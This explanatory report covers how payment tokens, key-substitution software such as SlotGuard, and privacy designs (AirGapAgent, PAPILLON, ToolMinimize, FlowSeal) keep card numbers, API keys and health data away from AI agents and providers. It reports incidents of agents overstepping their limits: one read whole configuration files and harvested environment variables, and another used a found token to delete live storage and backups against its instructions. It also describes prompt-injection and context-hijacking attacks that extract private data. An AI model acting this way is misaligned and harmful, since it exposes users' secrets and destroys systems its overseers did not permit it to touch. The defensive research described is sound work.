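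OpenAI's terms limit each approval to the merchant, items, amount, card and delivery details on the screen, and the agent must ask again if something important changes before payment. These terms define what the user agreed to, but if the token leaks, the user's protection depends on whether the card network would reject it at another shop or for a larger amount.

| | Agentic Commerce Protocol | AP2 | ChatGPT Wallet |
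|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the token | A payment processor, when the agent's company asks | The credential provider | The card network |
| What limits the purchase | Merchant, maximum amount, currency, checkout and expiry | The signed checkout, or constraints signed in advance | The purchase shown on the approval screen |
| Who can read the real card number, besides the bank and card network | The processor, and the agent's company if it collects the number | The credential provider | The processor behind the card form |
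| Record that the user agreed | The agent company's records | Signed mandates and receipts | OpenAI's record of the approval |

### What a thief could do with it

Suppose the patient's card has $5,000 of available credit. If the number, expiry date and security code leak from a transcript, a thief could spend up to that amount at shops that accept typed card details, until the bank blocks the card. US law caps a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges at $50, so someone else would probably bear most of the loss. The patient would still have to replace the card and update every subscription that uses it.

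If the leak instead exposes a token limited to one merchant, $40 and one hour, the most that can be lost is $40, or 1/125 as much. The real danger is even smaller, because the token can only pay the clinic, so a thief would gain an appointment at best. A one-time token also stops working once the clinic has charged it.

The token's expiry time matters because nobody can reliably delete every copy of a transcript. A card number left in an old log can be misused until the card expires or the bank replaces it, which may take years. If the log contains a token that expires at 3 pm instead, every copy becomes useless then, even if nobody finds it.

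Losses can exceed $40 if an attacker breaks into the company that issues or requests the tokens. An attacker who controlled the agent company's account with the processor could request a new token for each theft, and 100 tokens of $40 would total $4,000. A break-in at the vault could expose the card numbers. Tokenization makes each copy of the payment details less valuable, but it makes the vault and the issuing system more important to protect. Requiring the patient's approval for each purchase, on a device the agent doesn't control, limits what an attacker can do with a hijacked agent.

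A payment token limits what the agent can do as well as what it can see. If the agent follows an injected instruction to buy a $300 gift card from another website, a token for $40 at the clinic won't pay for it. Password filling still leaves the agent with an open session, and few websites offer a login that only allows someone to book one appointment.

If the clinic's portal already has the patient's card on file, a signed-in agent may be able to click "pay with saved card" and bypass the token. To keep the token's limits in force, the patient should remove saved cards from accounts the agent can use, or require a separate confirmation for payments.

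### Card-industry rules and the transcript

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to companies that store, process or transmit card details. It requires them to make the full card number unreadable, for instance by encrypting it, wherever they store it, including in logs and backups. Merchants and processors may not keep the card's security code after the bank has authorised the payment, even in encrypted form.

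An ordinary transcript makes these rules hard to follow. If the patient pastes the card details into the chat and the bank authorises the deposit at step 12, the harness resends the transcript, including the security code, to the provider at step 13. It is much easier to keep the code out from the beginning than to find and remove every copy in the transcript and the logs.

OpenAI tells users not to put card numbers, security codes or PINs into ChatGPT conversations or files, and to enter payment details only on its designated secure payment pages. It also makes customers solely responsible for following this instruction. That may settle who is at fault, but a card number pasted by mistake still ends up in the logs. A harness can catch many of these numbers before sending the text, because card numbers have a standard length and a final digit that software can check against the others. The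 harness can leave the last four digits in place, since PCI DSS allows companies to store and show them, and the agent needs only those to tell the patient which card it charged.

### Purchases that tokens don't fix

A clinic can't accept a shared payment token unless its payment software supports one, and an old payment page may accept only a typed card number. ChatGPT Wallet avoids this problem because its token looks like a card. Pogorelec (2026), in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*, reports that the tokens work with existing checkouts but that fraud filters may still reject the payment. Some merchants also block agents deliberately. Constantin reports that Amazon doesn't let agents buy on its platform and that United Airlines will stop them from booking tickets. When a token won't work, the patient can let the agent fill in the booking and then type the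 card number themselves.

The substitute number can cause smaller problems after the purchase. The last four digits on the receipt may not match the patient's card, so a clinic that looks up the payment by the card's last four digits might not find it.

Tokens also do little to hide what someone buys. The patient's bank learns that they paid $40 to a clinic, and if the clinic's name includes "anxiety", the bank learns something about their health. OpenAI's approval record includes the items too. The sample in Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows that a seller can receive the cardholder's name, the card's brand, last four digits and expiry date, and a "fingerprint" that identifies the card without revealing its number. The clinic already knows its patient's name, but these details could reveal a buyer's name to a shop where they hoped to buy anonymously.

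AP2 reduces this disclosure somewhat. The Payment Mandate refers to the checkout by its hash, so the credential provider can verify that the patient approved a particular checkout without needing the full description of the appointment. Someone could otherwise guess a short description by hashing likely appointments and looking for a match, so AP2 requires the clinic to sign the checkout with a method that includes randomness, which gives identical appointments different hashes. When the patient has signed constraints in advance, the agent must reveal only the ones needed to check the purchase. The provider that runs the model still sees whatever the agent read on the clinic's website.

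The agent can also make a bad purchase that stays within every limit. It might pay $40 to the right clinic at the right time for an appointment with the wrong specialist. Visa's example of asking ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150 has the same weakness, because a poor pair at $149 would qualify. Asking the patient to approve the exact purchase helps more than having them sign broad constraints in advance, provided they read the screen. Signed records may even make a complaint harder to win, because they can prove that the patient authorised "any first appointment up to $50". With ChatGPT Wallet, the merchant handles refunds and cancellations and the card issuer handles disputes, so the patient's chance of getting the money back may depend more on the clinic's cancellation policy than on the token.

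### What is in use at the end of 2026

The Agentic Commerce Protocol reached shoppers first, through Instant Checkout in ChatGPT, which OpenAI retired in March 2026. Ortutay and Sweet report that the service was prone to errors and charged merchants 4% of each sale. Lumar's *ACP*, a guide for website owners, cites an estimate by the research firm Forrester that only about 30 merchants went live with it. AAIF, an industry foundation for agent standards, says OpenAI then narrowed the protocol's use to product discovery so that merchants could run their own checkouts. The specification is still under development, and its latest version is dated 17 April 2026. Lago's *Shared Payment Tokens*, documentation from a billing company, describes Stripe's token as in public preview.

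AP2 is harder to assess because it works inside other shopping systems, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which carries AP2's mandates as an extension. The security company Descope reported in April 2026 that UCP powers checkout in Google's AI Mode and Gemini. The report doesn't show how many of those purchases use AP2 mandates, and Descope's comparison still listed Instant Checkout a month after OpenAI had closed it. Google has contributed AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops authentication standards. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce* describes UCP, Verifiable Intent and the card networks' agent payment systems as live or at an advanced stage of standardisation, and advises merchants to first make their ordinary web pages work for agents.

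ChatGPT Wallet is available only to US adults who subscribe to ChatGPT Pro, and only through OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots. Park notes that it accepts US-issued credit cards from American Express, Chase, Mastercard and Visa, but not debit cards. For now it asks users to approve every purchase, though OpenAI plans to let them approve purchases in advance within limits on spending, category or time. Approving each purchase may suit shoppers, since *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reported in September that many were still reluctant to let an agent make the final decision to buy.

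## Keys in coding work: replacing secrets before the transcript leaves the computer

In coding work, an API key often gets into the transcript although nobody typed it and the model had no use for it. It appears in the output of commands the agent runs or in files it opens to find out how a program works. Software on the developer's computer can replace keys with fakes before they enter the transcript, and in one set of tests agents completed nearly as many tasks with the fakes as with the real keys. But such software can replace only the keys it recognises, so developers also need keys that expire quickly and have few permissions, to limit the harm if one is missed.

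### How keys get in unasked

Suppose an experiment has stalled and a developer asks an agent to find out why. The agent runs `ps`, a command that lists the programs running on a computer, often with the full command that started each one. If the developer put a key in the command that started the experiment, the listing contains it. *SlotGuard* describes an audit of agent logs that found a real case of this, involving a key for Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service.

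Configuration files are an obvious way for secrets to enter the transcript. Many programs get their keys from a file called `.env`, or from environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to each program. An agent that opens `.env` to check a port number also receives every password in it. Error messages can expose passwords too, because a program that fails to reach its database may print the address it tried, which often includes a password.

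Some keys are in the transcript from the first request because coding agents load instruction files that describe the project, and some developers put keys in them. Radware's *The New .env* reports finding keys in such files, including keys for AI services, payment companies and live databases. In two-thirds of the projects that leaked a key this way, the key appeared nowhere else in the project's documentation, which suggests that people wrote it down specifically for the agent.

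Add-ons that print keys are probably less common than they first appear. Chen and colleagues traced 73.5% of the faults they found to debug output and similar sources, but those faults were in only 437 of the 17,022 add-ons. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports a search for the same fault in another registry, ClawHub. An automated search flagged 2,511 add-ons, about 5% of the total, and 433 of these had signs of a credential near the print command. The researchers checked all 433. Only 22 printed a real secret, and the others printed things like a server name or a masked preview. A sample of the remaining flagged add-ons suggested about 125 more leaks, which would bring the total to roughly 0.3% of the registry.

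Keys can also leak from the agent's own records. When a developer approves a command in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and chooses "don't ask again", the program saves the command, including any key in it, in a settings file. Some developers accidentally publish that file with the rest of the project. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026), the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials across 1,994 public projects on GitHub. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports that some of these were in agent transcripts that developers had stored with their code.

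### The assistant that read whole configuration files

Udinmwen (2026) reported in November, in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, that a coding assistant had admitted leaking passwords for live systems and HR tokens. It had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten coding sessions. When a configuration file was missing during a routine code review, the assistant collected all the computer's environment variables instead.

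The story appears to come from NordLayer, a security vendor, because TechRadar filed it under the names of NordLayer and its product AI Scout. NordLayer had launched AI Scout a month earlier (Udinmwen, *Businesses can now see how employees actually use AI*, 2026). The company sells a remedy for the problem in the story, since AI Scout monitors coding agents, checks prompts for credentials, and can warn the user, redact the credential or block the prompt (Foroudian, *AI Scout*, 2026).

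The assistant's admission is also weak evidence, because a model asked about its past behaviour may write an answer that fits the conversation but is wrong. A record of what left the computer would be much better evidence. The behaviour is still believable, because in a test by the blogger Kevin Roleke, every coding agent he asked to help set up a project sent at least one planted secret to its provider.

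The repetition occurs because each coding session starts with a new transcript. A warning the developer gave on Monday is gone on Tuesday unless someone saved it in an instruction file or the agent's memory. Even a saved warning is only more text in the model's input, and the task can outweigh it. This is a good reason to put the protection in software that runs the same way every time.

### How SlotGuard works

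Xia and Park, of the University of Illinois, presented SlotGuard in July 2026. It works mainly inside the harness, where it checks prompts, tool calls and tool results before they join the transcript. It can also run where the agent reads files, or in a gateway that forwards requests to the provider. A gateway can protect several agents at once, but it has less information about what each tool call is for.

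The design assumes that the provider is honest but may keep transcripts, and that the developer's computer is safe. Keeping keys from even an honest main provider is worthwhile because other companies may handle the prompts. Between July and November 2026, the security company Dragos put trap credentials into prompts to widely used AI services, and outsiders later used some of them, according to *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026).

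SlotGuard first finds the sensitive values. It uses fixed rules to search for file paths, email addresses, server names and keys in their many forms, such as login headers and passwords inside web addresses. An optional small language model on the developer's computer can also look for values that are hard to describe in a rule, such as a customer's name or a revealing filename. The model can't edit the transcript. It proposes a line number, the exact text and a type, and SlotGuard accepts the proposal only if the text occurs on that line and the task allows that type. This check rejects text the model invented, but it can't recover a name the model missed.

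SlotGuard then replaces paths and names, which identify someone but don't give access to anything, with typed placeholders that show what kind of value each one stands for. It replaces keys and passwords, which do give access, with random fakes in the same format. It keeps a table on the developer's computer that matches each original to its replacement.

Each placeholder for a path or name has an identifier, which SlotGuard computes as follows:

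`identifier = HMAC(k, type ‖ value)`

HMAC is a keyed hash that turns its input into a short string nobody can reproduce without the secret k. SlotGuard creates a new k for each coding session. Without it, the provider can't check guesses at likely paths by hashing them, a protection that AP2 gets from randomness. The sign ‖ means that SlotGuard joins the type and the value before hashing them, so "acme" gets one identifier as a folder and another as a customer's name.

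A value keeps the same identifier throughout a coding session, so the model can link two error messages about the same file. k changes in the next session, so the provider can't directly match identifiers between sessions. It may still connect the sessions through parts of the file path that SlotGuard left visible.

### One path and one key

Take the path `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`, which reveals a user, a company and a plan to dismiss someone. SlotGuard finds the longest part that it knows as the project's root folder, `/Users/alice/acme`, and replaces it. It keeps `legal`, because the folder's role may help the model, and replaces the revealing filename but not its ending. With numbers in place of the long identifiers, the provider receives:

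`[REPO_ROOT_1]/legal/[SENSITIVE_DOC_1].pdf`

The model can still tell that this is a PDF in the project's legal folder. If it asks a tool to extract the text, SlotGuard looks up both placeholders, checks their types and makes sure the real path is inside the folders the agent may use. It also rejects characters such as a semicolon, which could start a second command. The tool then opens the real file. The path stays hidden, but the extracted text goes to the provider, except for whatever SlotGuard recognises and replaces.

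Now take the key from the stalled experiment. If the real key starts with `9f3c`, the process listing might contain:

`AZURE_OPENAI_KEY="${AZURE_OPENAI_KEY:-9f3c...}"`

The symbols `:-` tell the computer to use the key that follows if the variable has no value. A scanner that looks for `api_key=` followed by a key can easily miss this, but SlotGuard has a rule for it. If the key has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, SlotGuard replaces it in the transcript with one picked at random from the roughly 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys in that format. The fake key reveals only the real key's length and character set.

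To restart the experiment, the model may write a command that contains `41ad...`. SlotGuard finds this fake key in its table and gives the real key to the program it starts, without writing the real key into the transcript. If the model makes up a different key, SlotGuard finds no match and leaves it unchanged, so the login fails.

A search for whole keys would miss a key that a script had split between two settings, and anyone with both lines could join the halves. SlotGuard therefore keeps a graph that links each protected value to text that contains it, to simple variations of it and to later mentions. The links depend on keywords and patterns, so SlotGuard can still miss a paraphrase such as "the file about the colleague we're letting go".

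### Why blunt redaction breaks tasks

Generic redaction would replace folders and files with `PATH` and every credential with `API_KEY`. If a program has a fault in one of three files, the model couldn't identify which file to open. It also couldn't distinguish a Python program from a PDF, or write a path that exists on the computer. Because redaction keeps no link to the original values, no later step could restore them in the model's command.

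When a key has been redacted, the model may treat the placeholder as a value the developer forgot to fill in and try to fix a fault that doesn't exist. It may also copy a placeholder such as `API_KEY` into a database address, where the program expects a password. Crude redaction rules can also remove harmless text. For example, a rule that detects US Social Security numbers by looking for three, two and four digits separated by hyphens will also redact a part number with that pattern.

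Typed placeholders avoid some of this. The tool VibeGuard, for example, replaces a key with a label containing the key's category and a hash, and can restore the original later. But the label doesn't look like a key or a path, and the model may copy it somewhere it doesn't fit. Fake values in the right format let the model write an ordinary command without knowing about the filter.

A fake key can mislead the model when the key itself is the problem. Some services start test keys and live keys with different letters, and a developer may have used the wrong one. If the fake keeps those letters, the model can spot the mistake, but the provider also learns which service the developer uses. If the developer copied one character wrongly, the model can't find the error in a random fake, so the developer would have to check the real key by hand or with a local program.

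### What the tests found

Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 simulated coding sessions. With typed placeholders, 23.5% of them leaked, and the same share leaked with fake keys but without the graph. The full system leaked none. Keys that the researchers had split into parts can account for all the leaks with the weaker methods, because there were 200 of these keys, all of them leaked, and 200 is 23.5% of 852.

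On this test, fake keys protected secrets no better than typed placeholders, though they did hide each secret's category, which typed placeholders always showed. The improvement came from the graph. The 23.5% leak rate for simple placeholders also depends on how many split keys the researchers chose to include. Real projects may contain fewer, and the rate would then be lower.

The researchers tested SlotGuard on 9,229 file paths in 30 simulated sessions. It removed all 20,814 characters they had marked as sensitive and kept the file ending in 93.6% of the paths.

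The main benefit of realistic replacements showed in a test of 200 tasks with four models:

| Share of tasks completed | DeepSeek-V3.2 | gpt-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 93.5% |
| Generic redaction | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Typed placeholders in VibeGuard's style | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5% | 98% | 100% | 93.5% |

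All four models completed just 5 of the 200 tasks with generic redaction. A more capable model probably wouldn't do much better, because redaction removes information it needs. Three of the models did almost as well with SlotGuard as with the original text, but DeepSeek failed 21 tasks that it could complete with the original.

A smaller test examined parts of the design separately. With a very small model, the full system completed 10 of 12 tasks. It completed 6 without the fake keys and 6 when it didn't keep the readable ends of paths. In that last version, none of the model's answers was ready to run as written. Twelve tasks are too few to measure the effects precisely, but the results suggest that both parts matter.

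The researchers also took file references from The Agent Company, a benchmark of simulated office work, and tested whether models could pick the right one. Models picked correctly in 87.5% to 95% of cases with SlotGuard, 26.9% to 36.9% with typed placeholders and none with generic redaction. This evidence is weaker than it may seem, because the researchers made the 160 test items from 40 file references, putting each into four different folders, and the models didn't have to complete the original office tasks.

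Fixed rules take about 14 millionths of a second to process a typical step, too little for developers to notice. The local model takes about three-quarters of a second and matters most for filenames such as `layoff_bob`. On a test of 30 names, the rules alone found 40% of the sensitive ones, while the rules and the model together found all of them. About one in six of the combined warnings was a false alarm. Turning the model off for speed would probably leave many revealing filenames undetected.

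### What still gets past it

The tests found no leaks among 852 credentials planted in made-up transcripts, but secrets in real projects could still leak. A company may use a key format that no rule covers, or a developer may write a password in a sentence. If neither the rules nor the local model finds the value, it goes to the provider unchanged.

The provider can still see the context around a hidden value. It can see that a legal folder contains a PDF, for example, and the developer's request to "check the severance terms" would give away much of what the PDF is about. The researchers didn't test whether a capable attacker could work out hidden values from such clues.

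In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, SlotGuard rejected or neutralised 23. It failed to refuse `/root/.ssh/id_rsa`, a path outside the project. This matters because the path is a standard location for the administrator's private key for logging in to other computers. The researchers say the fault is in how the prototype handles home folders and that it didn't affect how hidden values are restored. SlotGuard restored all 9,229 paths correctly and rejected 64 other attempts to misuse its placeholders.

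A bigger problem is that SlotGuard can't stop an agent hijacked by prompt injection from sending private data away, because it has to make real keys usable to commands that need them. The vault that Kenney and colleagues tested handles this better because it attaches a key only to requests for the service that issued it. But someone has to set up each service in the vault beforehand, while SlotGuard can also protect a forgotten key that turns up in a process listing.

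Where trusted software restores a key also affects whether the key gets saved to disk. If the harness restores the real key before saving an approved command, the "don't ask again" file will contain that key. Saving the model's version instead gives the file a fake key that is useless to anyone who finds it online.

### Blocking the file, or making the key worth less

A simpler approach is to keep the agent from ever opening a file that holds keys. The developer can give it a copy of `.env` that lists the setting names without their values. This is usually enough for writing code, because the code refers to a key by name. It also protects keys in unusual formats, which a filter might miss.

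The operating system should block the agent from opening the real file, because telling the agent not to open it isn't enough. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a survey of security in AI-assisted programming, notes that prompting alone doesn't reliably change what models generate. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) lists safeguards inside the agent's own process among the failures behind real security incidents. The block has to cover environment variables as well, or the agent can read those instead, as NordLayer's assistant reportedly did when it couldn't find a file.

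Keys are harder to protect when the agent has to run the program to test a change. The program needs its key, and a program that the agent starts can often be made to print it. The developer could run the test in a separate environment that returns only the results, or use a test key that works only on invented data. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's AI systems to find weaknesses, recommends a dedicated secrets manager that keeps keys out of the agent's reach. After assessing several agents over six months, the team listed secrets in plain text among the common failures in the agents it could exploit.

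Short-lived keys, like expiring payment tokens, reduce the harm when one of these measures fails. If a provider keeps a transcript for 30 days and the key in it works for one hour, the key is usable for at most one of those 720 hours. Expiry also limits the harm from leaks that scanners can't find. According to the survey, scanners search stored files, but an agent may print a key in output that nobody saves to the project.

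An expiry time doesn't help if the agent misuses the key immediately. NHI Mgmt Group's *AI agent secret sprawl exposes the real failure in runtime access* describes an agent that found a long-lived token in its workspace and used it to delete a company's live storage and backups, all within nine seconds. The agent could have done the same damage with a one-hour token. SlotGuard probably wouldn't have prevented the deletion either, since it would have restored the token for the delete command.

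The command would have failed with a narrower token, such as one that could change only the test system, or one that could read storage but not delete it. GitGuardian's *AI agents security for developers: don't let your agents become a liability* discusses what appears to be the same incident and attributes it to a key with too many privileges. The agent had instructions never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked, and it quoted them when it later explained what it had done.

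Many tools still don't use keys of this kind. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. It found that 88% need credentials and 53% rely on fixed keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% use OAuth, which can issue temporary access with limited rights. Another count found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for such servers on public GitHub pages, and 2,117 of them still worked.

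The software that requests short-lived keys must prove its identity, often with a longer-lasting secret. If the agent can read that secret, it can keep requesting new keys. That software should therefore run outside the agent's environment and give the agent only the key for the current task.

Some older services offer only permanent keys, or give every key full access. A filter such as SlotGuard is most useful for these services, because a key that gets into a transcript could remain dangerous for years. If that happens, the developer should replace the key at the service.

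## Health records: secrets the model has to read

A fake API key works because the model only has to put it in the right place, but a model can't check whether two drugs are safe together without knowing which drugs they are. Health details often have to reach the model and its provider. Software can still remove whatever the task doesn't need, and contracts and laws can limit what the recipients do with the rest. Removing data is more dependable, because a company can't leak a record or give it to a court if it never received it.

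### When a stand-in won't do

Suppose the patient takes sertraline for panic attacks and a surgeon prescribes the painkiller tramadol. Together the two drugs can cause serotonin syndrome, which can be life-threatening. If the harness replaces their names with "MEDICATION_1" and "MEDICATION_2", the model can't tell the patient whether the combination is safe. Realistic fakes work well for keys, but here they would be worse than placeholders. If software replaced tramadol with paracetamol, the model would probably answer that the combination is safe, and the patient might believe it.

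Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a formal version of this distinction. Let D be all the contents the data might have, and let S(d) be the sequences of actions that solve the task when the contents are d. The task is "data independent" if at least one sequence appears in every S(d):

`⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D`

An agent that sees only the names of hidden values can solve only data-independent tasks, where the same actions work whatever the values are. It can paste the reason for a visit into a form without reading it, but it has to read the reason to choose the type of appointment.

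Their system, Fides, gets around this by having a second model with no tools read the hidden value and return an answer in a fixed format, such as "general" or "mental health". The main model never sees the words "panic attacks", so it can't repeat them in an email. The provider still receives them if it runs both models. If the second model ran on the patient's device, only its answer would leave the device, although "mental health" reveals most of the secret.

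A program on the device could look up a simple pair of drugs in an interaction database without giving the model either name. That stops working when the patient adds that they had seizures as a child and asks whether it matters.

### Choosing the fields before anyone asks

*AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues, 2024), an early Google design for sending less data, splits the agent into two models. The first reads the user's task and full profile and selects the fields the task needs. The second receives only those fields and communicates with the outside party, such as a clinic or a restaurant. Nothing the outside party writes reaches the first model, so a false pretext can't make it select more fields.

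AirGapAgent is designed to defend against what the team calls context hijacking, in which an outsider invents a situation that would justify disclosure. In one example, a restaurant's booking system tells the agent that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless they learn the user's age. The team tested the agents on invented people with profile fields such as medications, mental health and favourite food. With Google's Gemini Ultra, an ordinary agent withheld 94.4% of the information it should have withheld when the outsider asked plainly, but only 45.2% under attack. AirGapAgent withheld 97.2% when asked plainly and 96.7% under attack.

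This protection made the agent less useful. Without an attack, AirGapAgent correctly answered 88.7% of the questions it should have answered, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent. To compensate, the agent can go back to the user when, say, a doctor needs to know about sleep habits that the task didn't mention.

The selection also depends on how precisely the user describes the task. When the team gave the first model only a broad area such as "health" or "recommend", the average privacy score fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. A filter can also be wrong about what a task needs. Gemini Ultra generated most of the labels that defined correct behaviour in these tests. The labels ruled out sharing a home address in all eight tasks, including a doctor's appointment, although many real clinics ask for one.

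AirGapAgent protects the patient's data from the third party the agent talks to, but not from the company running the first model. That model has to read the whole profile to select the fields the task needs, and in these tests it was a commercial model in the cloud. To keep the unused fields from that company, the patient would have to run the first model on their own computer.

### A local model as go-between

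*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) tries to reduce what the provider itself receives. A small model on the user's computer reads the full message and writes a new request without the private details. A stronger cloud model answers that request, and the small model uses the answer and the original message to write the final reply.

If the patient's message mentions their name, age, job, town and surgeon, the small model might send the provider only the question "Is it safe for an adult to take tramadol with sertraline?" The provider still sees both drugs but little else about the patient. The small model can then add to the reply that the patient should ring the surgeon before taking the tramadol.

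The test used 237 real messages that people had sent to ChatGPT. With the best local model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, the replies were at least as good as ChatGPT's original ones in 85.5% of cases, and 7.5% of the private details reached the cloud. The cloud model scored 88.2% on the unedited messages and 77.2% when software had redacted them, so rewriting preserved much more of the quality than redaction did.

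The local model scored 81.5% by itself, without sending out any data, so the cloud model added only four percentage points. Language models did the scoring, and human raters agreed with their quality scores only about two-thirds of the time, so a gap that small may not mean much. Both kinds of model have improved greatly since 2024. The method is worth using when the cloud model has much more medical knowledge than the local one. Otherwise, the patient may as well use only the local model.

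Rewriting can also damage a question. In one case the user wanted an email rewritten, and the local model sent the cloud a question about cheap ways to travel. In the drug example, dropping the words "had seizures as a child" would be dangerous, because tramadol can cause seizures. Patients would catch some of these mistakes if they saw the new request before it was sent.

The study contains little evidence about health data. Its messages came from job and visa applications, financial matters and quoted emails, where the private details are mostly names and companies. Li and colleagues note that medical conditions are harder to extract because people can describe them in many ways.

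### Trimming what the tools receive

The tools a model calls may not need every detail the model does. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests and checked what the models put into their tool calls. Between 81% and 88% of the calls contained something private that the tool didn't need. When asked to email a manager about a day off, all three models mentioned "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs". An explicit instruction to protect privacy, with examples, lowered the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3. These models are old now, but the tests by Goel and Gurevych found the same problem in much newer ones.

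ToolMinimize is software that sits between the model and its tools. It looks for private details in each call, works out from the tool's description which fields the tool requires, and rewrites the call. It can delete a field, make it less precise (for example, by rounding map coordinates), replace it with a harmless valid value, or shorten it.

A patient might ask about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, and the model might send the weather service the hospital's name and full address. A filter that looks for names and phone numbers would let the request through, although the hospital's name implies a cancer diagnosis. ToolMinimize scores the call by adding up its unnecessary details, each weighted for how sensitive it is and how far the user can trust the tool. The hospital's name scores 4, and the street address and postcode score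 3 each, for a total of 10. After the software changes the location to "New York, NY", the score is 0 and the forecast is just as useful.

On 307 calls from three live models, the software reduced this score by 81% to 92%. Every rewritten call still had the fields its tool required, but when the researchers ran 20 tasks against simulated services, four did not give equivalent results. All four involved maps, and the software had removed addresses that the route depended on. A patient who wants directions to a psychiatric clinic, for example, has to give the map service the clinic's address.

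The reductions also count only the details that the software detected. Its standard rules found 43.5% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers, and adding a language tool raised that to 73.9%. Still, the method helps against one of the most common and least necessary leaks. The standard version typically takes about two milliseconds. An optional version uses a language model to judge whether each detail is essential. It removes more from emails, but if the model runs in the cloud, its provider also receives the details.

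### Labels that follow the data

A program that examines one call at a time can't tell where the text came from. Information-flow control keeps track of this by attaching a label to each piece of data and giving a matching label to anything derived from it. In one scheme that Costa and colleagues describe, the label lists who may read the data, and a combination of two pieces keeps only the readers on both lists. Suppose the patient and the clinic may read a therapist's letter, while the patient and their manager may read a work calendar. For a summary of both:

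`{patient, clinic} ∩ {patient, manager} = {patient}`

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the matching rule for tool calls: data may leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. Software that applies this rule would block the email sending the summary to the manager, however the model worded the summary.

The labels have to last as long as the data. In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that they must persist from one session to the next. Labels that persist would keep the booking agent's saved note about panic attacks out of a later email to the manager. Information-flow control was the only protection surveyed by Lahjouji and Colaco that covered both inferences across sessions and secrets revealed by combining harmless pieces of information.

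Labels can also spread too far. Once the model has read the therapist's letter, anything it writes might depend on the letter, so a strict system would block even a birthday message to a friend. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion. The usual remedy is declassification, a controlled exception that lets specified information out.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) presents FlowSeal, which uses a language model to decide on those exceptions. Ordinary software intercepts every call that would write or share something. If the agent may be using a protected record and the recipient isn't approved, the software sends the record and the proposed output to a separate model, which returns SAFE or BLOCKED. This model doesn't receive the conversation, so an outsider has much less chance to persuade it.

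One of the team's attacks shows why filtering what the agent writes isn't enough. An agent works for Jane, who knows Mark's mental-health diagnosis. Mark's ex-wife wants to learn it, so she fills a shared page with true and false entries about him and asks the agent to delete the wrong ones. The agent writes nothing private, but only the true entries remain. In a test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack extracted 34.7% of the private items from an agent with an earlier defence and none from one with FlowSeal. Across all the tests, FlowSeal limited leaks to between 0% and 3.3%. Agents completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal, compared with 75.9% with the best alternative.

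FlowSeal's proof that protected data can't reach an unapproved recipient assumes that the checking model never wrongly answers SAFE. The tests didn't cover prompt injection. The checking model also receives the full text of the relevant records, so any provider hosting that model gets another copy. Like AirGapAgent, FlowSeal mainly protects the patient from people and companies other than the provider.

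### Filling in the clinic's form

Suppose the clinic asks a new patient to complete a form before the first appointment. The agent has access to a folder containing the patient's profile, a medication list and five years of therapy notes. A sensible division would be:

| Item | Should the model see it? | Should the clinic get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, date of birth, phone and insurance number | No, software on the device can fill them in | Yes |
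| Reason for the visit | Yes, to choose the right appointment | Yes |
| Medications and allergies | Only if the patient wants them checked or explained | Yes |
| Home address | No, or just the town if the patient wants travel advice | If the form asks |
| A sister's panic disorder | No | If the form asks about family history, without her name |
| Employer, therapy notes, Social Security number | No | No, unless the clinic explains why it needs them |

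The harness has to enforce the middle column before the first request. It should give the model a list of the form's fields and let local software fill in the ones the model doesn't need to read. It also has to hide those values when the page comes back, or the clinic's "please check your details" screen would expose the name and date of birth to the model provider.

If the clinic asks for something outside the plan, the agent should check with the patient. The agent should also title the calendar entry "Appointment", because the calendar company doesn't need the clinic's name.

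### Removing the name may not be enough

A health question can identify a patient even if it contains no name. Suppose a patient asks whether they can take iron tablets with trientine, a drug that doctors prescribe almost only for Wilson's disease. About 1 person in 30,000 has it, so a town of 60,000 would have about two cases. If the message also mentions the town and the patient's sex, it may describe only one person. Adding an age would make that nearly certain.

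The drug's name has to stay because the question is about the drug, but the town, sex and age can be removed. Without them, the question could have come from any of thousands of people. Removing the ordinary details around a rare one therefore protects privacy more than removing only the person's name.

In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ordinary details can identify a patient even when the name has been removed. Massachusetts had released hospital records of state employees without their names. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge for $20 and compared the two. Six people on the list had the same birth date as the state's governor. Three of them were men, and only one lived in the governor's postcode, so these details together identified his medical record. She later estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode could single out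 87% of Americans.

Another field can also contain an identifier. Bagdasarian and colleagues point out that an email address in the form firstname.lastname lets a reader guess someone's name, gender and ethnicity.

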